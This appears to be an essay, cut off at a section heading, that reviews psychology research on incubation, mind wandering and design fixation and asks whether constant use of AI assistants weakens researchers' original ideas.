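# Does constant AI assistance erode the incubation behind original research ideas?

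## What incubation is and how AI assistance could disturb it

In the psychology of creativity, incubation is a period in which a person sets a problem aside, usually after working on it consciously but sometimes before. An incubation effect occurs when people do better after such a period than after the same amount of continuous work. The idea is relevant to scientific research, where nobody can look the answer up and researchers have long told stories of ideas that came to them on a walk rather than at their desks.

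An AI assistant here means a large language model that a person uses through conversation or as an agent that carries out tasks. Because it is available at any hour and replies within seconds, a researcher can keep working on a problem without ever setting it aside. A researcher who consults an assistant at every step might lose whatever benefit incubation brings, become fixed on its suggestions, or end up with the same ideas as everyone else who asked. But an assistant could also help incubation by taking over routine work and leaving more room for breaks.

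### Poincaré's reports and Wallas's four stages

The most famous account of incubation comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, whose 1908 lecture *L'Invention Mathématique* describes how he wrote his first memoir on what he called Fuchsian functions. For fifteen days he tried to prove that no such functions could exist, working for an hour or two each day and trying a great many combinations without success. One evening he drank black coffee, which he didn't usually do, and lay awake while ideas collided in his head. By morning he had established that one class of the functions did exist. He then left on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He later had two similar insights, one on a seaside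 bluff after he had given up in disgust on some questions of arithmetic, and the other in a street during his military service.

Poincaré thought it more probable that unconscious work had continued during his rest than that the rest had simply refreshed him. He held that conscious effort has to come first, even if it seems to fail, and that conscious work has to follow, because a feeling of certainty is sometimes mistaken and unconscious work never produces a finished calculation. To explain why effort must come first, he compared the elements of a future idea to atoms hooked to a wall. Effort unhooks some of them, and they keep moving and colliding after the thinker has stopped. A new combination must include at least one atom that effort has loosened. He admitted that all this was very hypothetical.

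Graham Wallas, an English social psychologist and co-founder of the London School of Economics, made a general scheme out of such accounts in his book *The Art of Thought* (1926). It has four stages:

- Preparation: the thinker investigates the problem consciously and from every side.
- Incubation: the thinker stops thinking consciously about it.
- Illumination: the idea arrives, and no effort of will can force it.
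- Verification: the thinker tests the idea and gives it an exact form.

Some of Wallas's details matter more for AI than his list of stages. In the passages that The Marginalian's *The Art of Thought* (2013) reproduces, Wallas allowed either conscious work on other problems or rest from all conscious work during incubation. He often preferred the first because it saves time, and he advised starting several problems in succession and leaving them unfinished. He also expected the stages to overlap, so that someone reading the morning's letters might be incubating one problem while preparing a second and verifying a third.

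Creativity researchers still use the stages as a foundational model a century after the book, according to *Remembering the Stages, Forgetting the Person* (2026). The stages were based on little evidence from the start. Wallas relied largely on the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz's account of his own thinking, according to Stokes (2007) in *Incubated Cognition and Creativity*. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, stresses Wallas's debt to Poincaré and notes that Poincaré described events nearly 30 years old, although he was still an active mathematician and could have used more recent ones. Other famous stories have turned out to be false, including those of Coleridge composing *Kubla Khan* in a dream, Mozart receiving whole compositions without error, and Kekulé dreaming the ring structure of benzene.

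Even if Poincaré remembered accurately, his account would not settle whether the break helped. We don't know what he would have found had he skipped the excursion and kept working. People are also more likely to remember a walk that produced a theorem than the many that produced nothing. And his first breakthrough came during a sleepless night of involuntary work rather than during a break.

Stokes separates two claims that such stories tend to blur: that creativity requires incubation, and that it sometimes involves incubation. The anecdotes could support only the weaker claim. A habit that removed every pause would end original work if the stronger claim were true, but would remove only one of several sources of ideas if just the weaker one were.

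Unlike memoirs, experiments can compare people who take a break from a problem with people who don't. In the standard design, one group works without stopping, while another works for the same total time but has a break in the middle, which the experimenter fills with an unrelated activity called an interpolated task. Gilhooly reports that such experiments show a modest benefit on average, though psychologists have long disputed whether it comes from unconscious work, from forgetting bad approaches or from stray conscious thoughts about the problem. Researchers usually express the benefit as an effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. At *d* = 0.5, if scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the better group outscores about 69 per cent of the other group.

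### Fixation, originality and collective diversity

Fixation occurs when an example or a first approach keeps a person from seeing the alternatives. According to Stokes, people solving a problem retrieve or construct a wrong solution and then have a mental block that keeps them from the right one. On the forgetting account, a break helps because the wrong solution fades from memory. Fixation differs from an impasse, where a solver has no further idea how to proceed and usually knows it. A fixated person can keep working contentedly without noticing the problem.

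Originality is how unusual one person's idea is. Researchers measure it by asking raters or by how rarely the idea appears, often using a divergent thinking task, which has many possible answers. A common one asks for unusual uses for a brick. Collective diversity is how much the ideas within a group differ from one person to another. A fall in collective diversity is called homogenization.

The originality of individual ideas and the variety of ideas across a group can move in opposite directions. Imagine four researchers who each propose a project, and judges who score originality out of ten. Working alone, the researchers propose four different projects, which score 4, 5, 5 and 6. With an AI assistant, each scores 7, but three of them propose the same project. The average score has risen from 5 to 7, while the number of distinct projects has fallen from four to two. A funder who wanted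 four separate chances of a discovery now has two. The judges made no mistake, because they compared each proposal with what they knew of the field, not with the other three. If they had scored rarity within the group, the three matching proposals would have done badly, so the findings of a study of AI and creativity can depend heavily on which measure it uses. Experiments have now reported this combination of better individual work and less varied collective work, and Polyak and Balkhyoor (2026), in *Before the Prompt*, treat it as a paradox in need of explanation.

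### Three ways constant AI use could do harm

Suppose a researcher, Ruth, has built a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags false statements. It works on geography but fails on medicine because it has learned to recognise a confident tone. The true statements in her geography data happen to sound confident, while true statements about medicine are hedged. Ruth doesn't know this. She has tried everything she can think of and is at an impasse.

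AI assistance could disturb incubation by filling the time when a researcher would otherwise leave a problem alone. Ruth used to stop working on the detector when she left the laboratory. Now she types questions about it on the train and reads the replies over dinner. Any harm comes from losing that break, even if the replies are sensible. Wallas had a similar worry about books. According to the blog post *Can reading really do harm?* (2022), he thought passive reading might be the greatest danger to incubation because it occupies the mind with someone else's work when it should be resting. The blogger disagrees, and mentions that Wittgenstein turned to detective stories when he tired of logic. Wallas also counted work on other problems as incubation, so Ruth would lose little if she spent the train journey asking about a different project instead of the detector.

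*Creative Skill and Cognitive Transitions in the Age of Prompt Based AI* (Glowicka, 2026) argues more broadly that the cycle of prompt and response inherently removes the transitions between modes of thought on which creative skill depends. Glowicka draws this framework from two decades of composing music with algorithms, so applying it to researchers is an argument by analogy. Wallas's account of intimation, the moment when a person senses that an idea is about to surface, suggests a more specific problem. Gilhooly notes that Wallas advised dropping all distractions at that point, and a researcher who reaches for her phone to consult an AI assistant does the opposite.

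**Content.** Ruth asks the assistant why the detector fails, and it replies that medical terms are probably rare in her training data. This is plausible, so she spends two weeks collecting medical examples. The detector improves a little, which encourages her to collect more. All her ideas are now about the quantity of data, and it does not occur to her that the detector might be tracking tone. If ten other researchers with the same trouble asked much the same question, they could get much the same reply and fixate on the same explanation, which would homogenize the group's ideas.

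Polyak and Balkhyoor suggest that the narrowing starts earlier, before the AI replies. To write a prompt, a person has to put a half-formed idea into words, and then into wording that tends to get good results from the system. A designer who asks for "futuristic organic furniture" has already picked a recognisable genre from a range of less settled possibilities. In Ruth's case, typing "why does my detector fail on medical data?" makes medicine the subject, when the real subject is tone. Polyak and Balkhyoor concede that poets and theorists often find their ideas by writing them down, so putting things into words cannot be harmful in itself. They hypothesise that the harm comes from having to do it too soon, and leave this for others to test.

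AI assistance could cut short the effort that comes before incubation. Had Ruth asked the assistant on the morning she first saw the failure, she would have had a serviceable answer by lunch and skipped the weeks of failed attempts. In Poincaré's account, those attempts loosen the atoms. A walk after ten minutes of prompting would give her unconscious very little to work with, however long and quiet the walk. *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), a study of students making music, draws the same contrast between ideas that form gradually from vague beginnings and AI output that arrives nearly finished. A programmer interviewed for *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026) used the title phrase to describe handing the creative thinking over to the model.

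This argument depends heavily on preparation being necessary, which is open to doubt. Some experimenters use what Gilhooly calls immediate incubation, where the break comes straight after the instructions, before any work on the problem. If such breaks help, a short preparation may do less harm than Poincaré would have thought, at least on small laboratory problems.

The three call for different remedies. If Ruth made a rule of working alone for a week before consulting the assistant, she would protect her preparation and have some ideas of her own before she saw its suggestions, but her evenings would be unprotected once the week was over. Leaving her phone at the laboratory would protect her evenings, but it would not undo the effect of a suggestion she had read that morning.

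### Two ways it could help

An agent can do work that used to keep Ruth at her desk. She asks one to rerun the detector on twelve sets of data and turns to a paper on something else while it runs. This is close to what Wallas recommended. *On Repeat* (2026), a study of how people organise creative work, likewise treats switching between tasks as a form of incubation, since each switch takes a person away from the current problem for a while. But if Ruth checks the agent's progress every few minutes, she keeps thinking about the detector and again loses time away from the problem.

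A suggestion can also supply the cue that ends an impasse. *From Overload to Insight* (2025) describes outside inspirations, including those generated by a language model, as stimuli that can prompt new solutions. It also notes that people may struggle to spot what is useful in an example from a distant field and apply it to their own. For example, the assistant might mention in passing that speech recognisers trained on newsreaders can do badly on casual conversation. Ruth, who knows her detector's failures in detail after weeks of work on them, would see at once that it too may have learned a style of speaking.

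The same remark on the first morning might have meant nothing to her, or it might have led her to spend two weeks studying speech recognition. The same suggestion can therefore help or harm, depending on how much work she has already done and perhaps on how far the suggestion is from her current approach.

### Which studies can test which route

No single kind of study can test all five routes.

| Route | Studies that can test it | Main weakness |
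|---|---|---|
| Time (harm) | Diaries, or questions sent at random moments, on where ideas arise and what people do in pauses | They cannot show that losing the pauses caused a loss of ideas |
| Content (harm) | Experiments that show some people an example or an AI suggestion first, then compare the ideas within and between groups | Most tasks are short and matter little to the participants |
| Effort (harm) | Experiments that give AI help before or after a person's own attempt, and tests of unaided work once the help ends | Minutes of preparation stand in for weeks |
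| Freed time (help) | Workplace studies of how people spend the hours that agents save | People who take up agents early may differ from those who do not |
| Cue (help) | Experiments that hold a suggestion back until the solver reaches an impasse | An impasse on a puzzle may not resemble one in research |

Publication records can add evidence on homogenization across a field, for instance by measuring whether papers have become more alike since researchers started using AI, but they cannot show how any one author arrived at an idea.

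In a within-person experiment, Saghi and colleagues had each of 20 programmers do some tasks with an AI assistant and others without. Half began with the assistant and half without it, to keep the order from distorting the result. Comparing each programmer's assisted and unassisted work largely removes the effect of differences in skill between people. However, in the unassisted sessions programmers also couldn't use web searches or any other outside resource. Although well run, the experiment therefore answers a narrower question than it may seem to, because it compares AI with no outside help, and few programmers work that way.

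To test the content and effort routes, Polyak and Balkhyoor propose comparing people who prompt an AI immediately, after a delay, or not at all. They would measure how varied the ideas are, how fixated people become, and how many of their own alternatives they can recall later.

The most direct test would assign people to four groups, with or without a break and with or without an AI assistant. If constant access to AI erodes incubation, the break should help people with the assistant less than it helps those without. No such experiment appears to exist, so anyone arguing either way has to infer the answer by combining findings from separate studies, often with different people and different tasks.

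## Laboratory experiments on setting a problem aside

### Delayed and immediate breaks

Gilhooly, Georgiou and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Wait to Incubate*, used both of the main designs for incubation experiments. They asked 184 students at the University of Hertfordshire for uses for a brick other than the normal one, and put each student on one of three schedules:

- Delayed incubation: five minutes listing uses, four minutes on an unrelated interpolated task, then two more minutes listing uses.
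- Immediate incubation: instructions for the brick task, four minutes on the interpolated task before any work on the brick, then seven minutes listing uses.
- Control: seven minutes listing uses without a break.

Everyone therefore spent seven minutes thinking of uses for a brick. Some students filled the break with anagrams and others with mental rotation (recognising an object from different angles). At the end, the students circled the uses that had first occurred to them during the session, so that the experimenters could tell new ideas from remembered ones.

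Students who had a break listed more uses than the controls, and more new ones. An immediate break helped more than a delayed one. Students in the delayed groups did no better than the controls before the break and did better only in the last two minutes, as we would expect if the break caused the improvement. The controls also did anagrams and rotations, in a random order, so some started the brick task after several minutes of puzzles. The order made no significant difference to their scores, which counts against the idea that puzzles merely warm people up.

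The students with a break finished eleven minutes after they started, and the controls finished after seven. No group worked on the brick for all eleven minutes, although that comparison is important to the question about AI. The results therefore favour a break that doesn't reduce working time. Ruth, the researcher with the faulty detector, loses working time when she stops prompting an AI on the train. The experiment doesn't show whether a four-minute break would help her more than four more minutes of work.

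*A Review of Experimental Research on Incubation in Problem Solving and Creativity*, by Dodds, Ward and Smith, describes a looser method that other experimenters use. People try a whole set of problems and try them again later, sometimes without a planned break. The experimenters assume that the time between the two attempts allows incubation. Of the 16 experiments that used this method, 13 reported an effect, compared with 16 of the 23 that interrupted work on a single problem. Without a comparison group that works continuously, though, people may succeed the second time simply because they had another try.

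### How large the benefit is

Dodds and colleagues reviewed 39 experiments, of which 26 found an incubation effect, 10 didn't and 3 found it only in certain groups of people. Counting results this way gives a tiny effect the same weight as a huge one, whereas a meta-analysis averages the effect sizes.

The best-known meta-analysis, Sio and Ormerod's *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), covers 117 studies. Gilhooly quotes its average effect as *d* = 0.29, but he and his colleagues had earlier quoted 0.32. On either figure, the average person who takes a break outscores about 62 per cent of those who don't. Breaks helped more with divergent thinking tasks than with puzzles that have one right answer. Gilhooly and colleagues put the average effect for divergent tasks at 0.65, but because the quoted figures vary, the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

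Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, combined 195 effect sizes from 52 studies of creative tasks. They found an average effect of *d* = 0.393, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.253 to 0.533. With an effect of that average size, a typical person given a break would outscore about 65 per cent of people not given one. The figure would be 60 per cent at the low end of the interval and 70 per cent at the high end.

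The two meta-analyses differ on how demanding the break should be. Sio and Ormerod found a smaller benefit when people filled the break with a demanding task. To their surprise, an easy task worked better than rest on word puzzles that require insight. Liu and colleagues found that mental load made no difference. If Sio and Ormerod are right, a break spent thinking hard about another subject would help Ruth less than one spent washing up.

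Liu and colleagues found that the type of hint mattered when they compared studies in which people saw misleading hints with studies in which the hints were helpful or irrelevant. In their abstract, they describe the effect with misleading hints as "stronger and more negative" but interpret it as a sign that breaks encourage unconventional thinking. That description and interpretation are hard to reconcile, so the result only weakly supports any particular explanation of incubation.

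Both averages could be too high because of publication bias. Experimenters who find no effect are less likely to publish, so a meta-analysis of mainly published work will overestimate the benefit. The abstracts of the two meta-analyses don't give an estimate corrected for this. When Sio later worked on a meta-analysis of 169 studies of creativity training, the team included many unpublished results and criticised earlier meta-analyses of training for overlooking the bias, which could easily affect research on breaks too. An average effect of 0.3 or 0.4 is therefore better read as an optimistic estimate than as a settled one.

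### How much work should come first

Sio and Ormerod also found that breaks helped more after longer preparation. The clearest example comes from two experiments that Silveira ran in 1971, which Dodds and colleagues describe. The experiments used a puzzle in which a man has four chains of three links each and wants to join them into a closed loop. Opening a link costs 2 cents and closing one costs 3 cents, and he has only 15 cents. Most people try to join the chains end to end, which means opening and closing four links for 20 cents. The solution is to open all three links of one chain and use them to join the other three chains.

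In the second experiment, Silveira interrupted people after 13 minutes and gave them a break of three and a half hours. Eighty-one per cent of them solved the puzzle, compared with 38 per cent of those who worked for the same 35 minutes without a break. In the first experiment, she had interrupted some people after only three minutes. When she combined the results of the two experiments, those people did no better than the controls.

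In the brick task, by contrast, the students who took their break before starting work gained most. The kind of task may explain this. Gilhooly and colleagues compare their result with an experiment on decisions, where a delayed break worked better than an immediate one. People making the decision had to learn new facts about their options, while anyone who has handled a brick already knows what the brick task requires.

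Research is more like the decision task. Until Ruth has studied her detector's failures, she doesn't have the facts an idea would have to combine. We can reasonably infer that if an assistant answered her on the first morning, she would have fewer facts to draw on during a later break. That inference rests on a difference between small laboratory tasks, and none of these experiments had people prepare for weeks.

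### Why a break might help

Gilhooly and colleagues found no sign that students kept thinking about the brick during the break, which would have given them more working time than the controls. They noted that earlier researchers seemed never to have checked this. Thinking about the brick should have left students with fewer puzzles solved, but they solved as many anagrams and rotations during the break as the controls did when they had only the puzzles to think about. Students who did worse on the puzzles did not do better on the brick either. Only one of eight correlations between the two scores was significant, and in that one, students who did well on the puzzles also did well on the brick.

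Gilhooly's conclusion that it is safe to rule out such intermittent conscious work is too strong. Students got only about four rotations right in four minutes, so a few seconds of thinking about bricks would barely show in their scores, and each break group had only 22 to 30 people. A four-minute break also gives people less opportunity to consciously work on the problem than a weekend would.

Smith and Blankenship defended the forgetting account in 1991, and Gilhooly describes a later experiment by Smith that tested it. Smith gave people word problems with helpful or misleading hints. When they failed, he gave them breaks of different lengths, then asked them to recall the hints and try the problems again. People who had seen misleading hints were more likely to solve a problem if they had forgotten its hint, and longer breaks made forgetting more likely. This supports the account quite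 directly because Smith measured the forgetting itself.

Segal (2004) argued that people don't even need to forget. He gave them a figure in which a parallelogram lies across a square and asked for the sum of the two areas. The calculation is easy once a person sees the shapes as two right-angled triangles that slide together into a rectangle. People worked until they felt they had reached an impasse. Some then had a break of 4 or 12 minutes, which they spent on a crossword or leafing through newspapers. A break helped, but its length and the activity made no difference. If breaks helped by giving people time to forget, 12 minutes should have helped more than 4. Segal proposed that a person at an impasse only needs to take their attention off the problem to be able to start afresh.

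Brainstorming can also loosen a fixed approach, even without a break. In an experiment by Kaplan that Dodds and colleagues review, people practised measuring out water with three jugs, using the same formula each time. They then got problems where an easier formula also worked. People who did a word test in between were less likely to stick to the old formula. People who took no break but spent two minutes brainstorming methods before each problem also stuck to the old formula less than the controls did. An assistant that asked Ruth for three other explanations before offering its own might have a similar effect, though nobody in Kaplan's experiment had help with the brainstorming.

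Neither forgetting nor a shift of attention can easily explain why an immediate break works, because someone who hasn't started on a problem has no wrong approach to abandon. Gilhooly and colleagues therefore favour unconscious work, the explanation that Poincaré preferred. They suggest that thinking of one idea makes related ideas easier to reach, and that this activation keeps spreading through memory while the person does something else. Some of the ideas it brings together will be useful. They don't think the mind can unconsciously reason the way it does consciously, because a task like multiplying 364 by 279 requires a person to hold intermediate results in mind, which they think can't happen without awareness.

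The argument relies on ruling out the alternatives, so it is only as strong as the case against them. More direct evidence is mixed. If unconscious work on a verbal problem uses verbal abilities, a break spent on anagrams should interfere with that work and help less than a break spent on mental rotation. On the forgetting account, anagrams should help more, because similar material speeds up forgetting. In the 2012 experiment, the two kinds of break helped equally, which fits neither account. Gilhooly and colleagues suggested that people partly picture the brick, so the task isn't purely verbal.

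A follow-up in 2013 used one verbal and one spatial creative task. Gilhooly reports that each task benefited more from a break spent on the other type of activity, as we would expect if people work on a problem unconsciously during a break. Fatigue with one type of activity could also explain this result, but that is less plausible because the break came before any work on the main task.

Another reason for caution is that Gilhooly and colleagues list four failed attempts to reproduce the benefit of an immediate break for decision making. Gilhooly reports that a later meta-analysis of 92 decision studies nevertheless found a small average benefit (*g* = 0.224).

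Colleen Seifert and colleagues proposed in 1995 that a break can help by exposing people to outside cues. On their account, which they called opportunistic assimilation, a failed attempt leaves the problem marked in memory as unsolved, so the person later notices a useful cue they would otherwise have missed. A walk or a conversation supplies such cues, and preparation teaches the person what is missing. This can't be the whole explanation, since students improved after four minutes of mental rotation, which provides few cues about bricks. But most breaks outside the laboratory provide many more cues.

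### If the break goes to prompting an AI

If Ruth is at an impasse and spends her train journey asking an AI assistant about the detector, the explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Expected result of prompting about the same problem |
|---|---|
| Intermittent conscious work | No loss. Prompting is more of the conscious work that produces the benefit |
| Forgetting | A loss if the exchange keeps reminding her of her wrong approach, but less of one if the replies lead her to another |
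| Shift of attention | A loss, because her attention never leaves the detector. A few minutes on something else could restore the benefit |
| Unconscious work | A loss, because the exchange occupies the mental abilities that unconscious work needs |
| Opportunistic assimilation | A gain if a reply happens to contain what she is missing, and little effect otherwise |

Nobody appears to have tested these predictions directly. The explanations with the best experimental support are forgetting or a shift of attention for people who are stuck, and unconscious work for people who haven't started. All of them imply that someone who kept prompting an assistant about the same problem would lose the benefit of the break. But the loss can be no larger than that benefit. If it is about 0.3 or 0.4 of a standard deviation, an assistant that reliably gave Ruth better ideas could more than make up for it.

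What she asked about would also matter. Questions about a different project would let her forget her approach to the detector and shift her attention as well as reading a novel would. The conversation would still be a poor break only if the unconscious-work account is right, and then mainly for a verbal problem, since reading and typing occupy verbal abilities. An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving people who are stuck four kinds of break: prompting an AI about the same problem, prompting it about another problem, reading, and doing a spatial puzzle.

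### Mind wandering

A popular explanation of incubation, which combines several of these ideas, is that people's minds wander to unrelated things during a dull activity, and this wandering brings together ideas that focused thought would keep apart. If this were why breaks work, an assistant that filled every dull moment would harm incubation even when people used it for subjects other than the problem they had set aside.

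Much of the experimental support comes from Baird and colleagues (2012). They had people list unusual uses for everyday objects, gave each group an easy task, a demanding task, a rest or no break, and then had everyone return to the same objects. The easy-task group reported more mind wandering than the demanding-task group, and improved more than any other group. Murray, Liang and colleagues report in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?* that other papers had cited the experiment 914 times by April 2021.

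Murray and colleagues tried to reproduce the result in two experiments, with 443 people in the final analysis. Participants watched a series of digits. In the easy version, they said whether each red digit was odd or even. In the hard version, they said whether the digit two places before the red one was odd or even, so they had to keep recent digits in mind. Every minute or so, the researchers interrupted the task to ask participants what they had just been thinking about. Baird and colleagues had asked about mind wandering only once, after the break, when people may have forgotten.

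In the first experiment people did the digit task for 15 minutes and then listed uses for a brick. They were thinking about something other than the digits at 39 per cent of the interruptions in the easy version and 18 per cent in the hard one. Raters gave their ideas almost the same average score for creativity, 2.53 out of 5 after the easy version and 2.48 after the hard one. The difference was *d* = 0.12, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.41. That interval is consistent with a modest benefit, but a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no difference by a factor of about 4.6.

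This first experiment didn't copy the original closely, because people had done no work on the brick before the digit task. In the second, people listed uses for a marble or a balloon for two minutes, did the digit task for 12 minutes, and then listed uses for both objects. Mind wandering differed even more between the two versions of the task, at 44 and 13 per cent. Average scores on the repeated object were 2.48 after the easy task and 2.51 after the hard one. People who reported more mind wandering didn't improve more. Smeekens and Kane, and later Steindorf and colleagues, had also found no relation between mind wandering and later scores on such tasks.

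Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, reached the same result with 85 people from a Chinese university and a food-processing company. They separated mind wandering that people were aware of from mind wandering they noticed only when interrupted. Neither kind was related to improvement in listing uses for objects. Results were mixed on word puzzles with one right answer. Aware mind wandering correlated with more improvement on easy puzzles that people had already seen, while unaware mind wandering correlated with less improvement on new puzzles of moderate difficulty. These were two significant correlations among many, and the researchers did not assign people to let their minds wander, so the findings are better treated as leads for further research.

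Participants listed many more uses after the break than before it, which Du and colleagues interpret as an incubation effect. But no group worked continuously for comparison, so practice and a second attempt at the same objects could account for the improvement.

The failed replications don't settle whether breaks help. Murray and colleagues compared one kind of break with another, so both kinds may have helped equally, or neither may have helped. Experiments that compared a break with continuous work often found a benefit even when the break demanded attention. Breaks spent on anagrams and mental rotation helped students with the brick task, and in Segal's experiment a crossword worked as well as browsing newspapers. Forgetting a wrong approach requires time away from it, and shifting attention requires only something else to attend to, so neither depends on letting the mind drift.

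Another of Kaplan's experiments suggests that a break from one problem can be spent working on others. Control participants spent ten minutes on a question about the consequences of an imaginary event, then worked through four other problems one at a time. A second group moved between the five problems, splitting its ten minutes on each into two sittings. Dodds and colleagues report that the second group produced an average of 20.4 ideas about the imaginary event, compared with 15.7 for the controls. A researcher could work this way while using an AI assistant all day, provided the assistant didn't keep bringing her back to the problem she had just left.

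Murray and colleagues leave open the possibility that mind wandering helps creativity. They point out that their measure counts any thought about something else, such as worrying about an exam or planning the evening, and that such thoughts can be as fixed as work on a problem. A measure of how freely thoughts move might give a different result. They also doubt that an impersonal task and 15 minutes are enough, and prefer to study people's own problems over days or weeks, as a diary study of physicists and writers did.

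### Short breaks and small problems

The doubt about timescale applies to most of this research. A typical break lasts minutes, and participants work on a problem they didn't care about before arriving and won't think about afterwards. Many participants are students, although Murray and colleagues used paid online workers with an average age of about 40. More importantly, listing uses for a brick produces many small ideas quickly, while Ruth needs one good explanation that survives testing. Gilhooly says his account fits relatively small problems best and needs further development to cover larger, real-life ones.

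Two experiments came closer to research, but as a result neither controlled what participants did during the break. In the earliest incubation experiment, from 1938, Patrick asked people to propose scientific methods for studying the effects of heredity and environment. One group gave its proposals in a single session. The other kept a diary of its ideas and returned two to three weeks later with proposals that scientists rated more highly. But as Dodds and colleagues point out, Patrick never told the diary group to stop working on the problem, so its members may have done better just because they worked on it longer.

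Olton (1979) gave a difficult chess problem to chess players, who could be expected to care about it. One group had to take a two-hour break at a time of their choosing. Half of this group solved the problem, as did half of those who worked straight through. Many players came back early from the break, and many from both groups stayed after the experiment to discuss the solution. Their interest made the experiment more realistic, but it also gave them a reason to keep thinking about the problem during the break.

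## Laboratory experiments on seeing examples before thinking

One explanation of incubation is that a break gives people time to forget a wrong approach. Researchers have also run experiments on how people pick up a wrong approach. They show some participants an example before the work starts, then compare those participants' ideas with the ideas of participants who saw none. Most of these experiments are older than AI assistants, but someone who reads an assistant's suggestion before thinking is in much the same position as a participant who saw an example.

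### Copied cups and creatures

Jansson and Smith, who first reported design fixation in 1991, asked engineering students and professional designers to design objects such as a bicycle rack for a car, a disposable spill-proof cup and a measuring cup for blind people. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports that half the participants saw a picture of an example design and half read only the problem. Both groups produced about as many designs, but those who saw the example copied more of its features, including unsuitable ones that the instructions explicitly ruled out. If the example lacked something important, such as an overflow device on the measuring cup, they tended to leave it out too.

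In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) chose tasks with no practical requirements, since an engineer might copy a feature just because it works and a better one is hard to think of. They gave 94 psychology students 20 minutes to draw new creatures for an uninhabited planet like Earth, and another 20 minutes to draw new toys. Before each task, half the students studied three examples for 90 seconds. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail, and the example toys all involved a ball, electronics and vigorous physical activity.

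Students in both groups drew about three creatures each. On average, 37 per cent of a student's creatures had a tail if the student had seen the examples, compared with 15 per cent if not. Antennae appeared on 17 per cent with examples and 5 per cent without, but four legs were only slightly more common among students who had seen the examples. Averaged over the three features, the figures with and without examples were 24 and 11 per cent for creatures, and 35 and 22 per cent for toys.

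In a second experiment, 91 students saw both sets of examples at the start. They then waited 23 minutes before using one of the sets, and spent most of that time on the other task. When students drew creatures straight after the examples, those who had seen them scored 23 percentage points higher for copying than those who hadn't. After the delay the gap was 16 points, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The two comparison groups had only 11 and 14 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline in the effect. Still, it gives little reason to think that working briefly on something else will stop an example from influencing people.

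A creature with a tail copied from an example can still be imaginative in other ways. Marsh et al. (1996), in *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity*, found the same copying in three more experiments. They also examined how many designs people produced and how elaborate the designs were, and qualified the claim that copying constrains creativity.

### Why trying to avoid an example often fails

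Students might have copied because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Smith and colleagues tested this with 80 students in four groups. One group saw no examples, and another saw examples without comment. The experimenters told a third group that such examples restrict creativity and asked for ideas as different from them as possible. They told a fourth group that the examples were among the best ideas so far and asked for more like them.

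The average copying score was 16 per cent without examples and 25 per cent with examples alone. It was 33 per cent among students who tried to be different and 44 per cent among students who tried to be similar. The rise from 25 to 33 was not significant, so we can't conclude that trying to be different increased copying, but it clearly didn't remove the effect of the examples. Asking for similar ideas raised the score, so students who weren't asked for them can't have been copying as much as they could.

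Smith and colleagues think people remember the examples without meaning to. They compare this to a finding in memory research: when people have learned a list and the experimenter reminds them of some items, they recall fewer of the others. The reminders come to mind so readily that they block the rest. An example can likewise block ideas the person would otherwise have had.

A simpler explanation may be that students didn't notice all the features the three creatures shared, since the experimenters hadn't pointed them out. A student could have drawn a creature with a very different body and thought it was different enough, without noticing the tail. This can't explain why people in Jansson and Smith's experiments used features that the instructions had named and forbidden, but it probably applies to most AI suggestions, since nobody points out which assumption the reader should question.

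An example can also influence people through its theme. Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999), in *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, showed people examples whose shared features all related to hostility. People then gave their own creations hostile features that none of the examples had. Suppose Ruth ignores the assistant's explanation that medical terms are rare in her data. She might wonder instead whether she has too few long sentences or too few sources. These ideas are different from the assistant's, but they still concern what her data lacks, and she is no closer to noticing tone.

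Explaining the problem to people may work better than telling them to be different. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, gave 12 teams of master's students three of Jansson and Smith's problems. Teams that had first learned about design fixation and its effects copied fewer elements of the examples than the control teams (*p* = 0.025). The sample is small, but the result is some evidence that people can reduce fixation even after seeing an example. Their field of training may matter too. When Purcell and Gero repeated the original experiment, mechanical engineers fixated on the examples and industrial designers did not.

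### When examples help

Designers look at earlier work on purpose, with good reason. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) is a meta-analysis of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to them and covered fewer categories, as expected from the classic experiments. But their ideas were more novel, and people who copied more tended to have better solutions. The gains in novelty and quality were larger when people saw fewer and less common examples. A single uncommon example worked best, perhaps because it led people to search one remote area deeply instead of moving between several familiar ones.

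The classic experiments measured fixation by counting copied features, so people who scored high on fixation did not necessarily lack originality. A person who copies features from a strange example may produce stranger ideas than one who sees no example. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) likewise proposed in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* that some examples restrict people while others stimulate them.

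Incomplete examples may also do less harm. Cheng and colleagues found that rough, abstract or partly finished ideas led people to think more divergently and fixate less than polished ones. In *Inkspire* (Lin, Kittur and colleagues, 2025), seven professional car designers complained that AI images were "too complete" to build on, and felt they could only use such an image or throw it away. Lin and colleagues built a drawing tool that turns AI images back into faint sketches for the designer to draw over. It also offers analogies for abstract requests, such as a tortoise for a "protective" car. Users rated it higher for inspiration and exploration than a standard image generator that also accepted sketches. Because the tool combined several changes, we can't tell from this comparison how much the roughness of the sketches contributed.

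There is less evidence that a varied set of examples helps. Smith and colleagues used examples that all shared three features, so a mixed set might not have pushed students in any one direction. But Sio and colleagues found that fewer examples worked better, so there is reason to doubt that a long, varied list would beat one well-chosen unusual example. None of these conditions is a firm rule. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 such experiments, counted 14 factors that researchers had varied and found large differences in both methods and results.

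### AI images as examples

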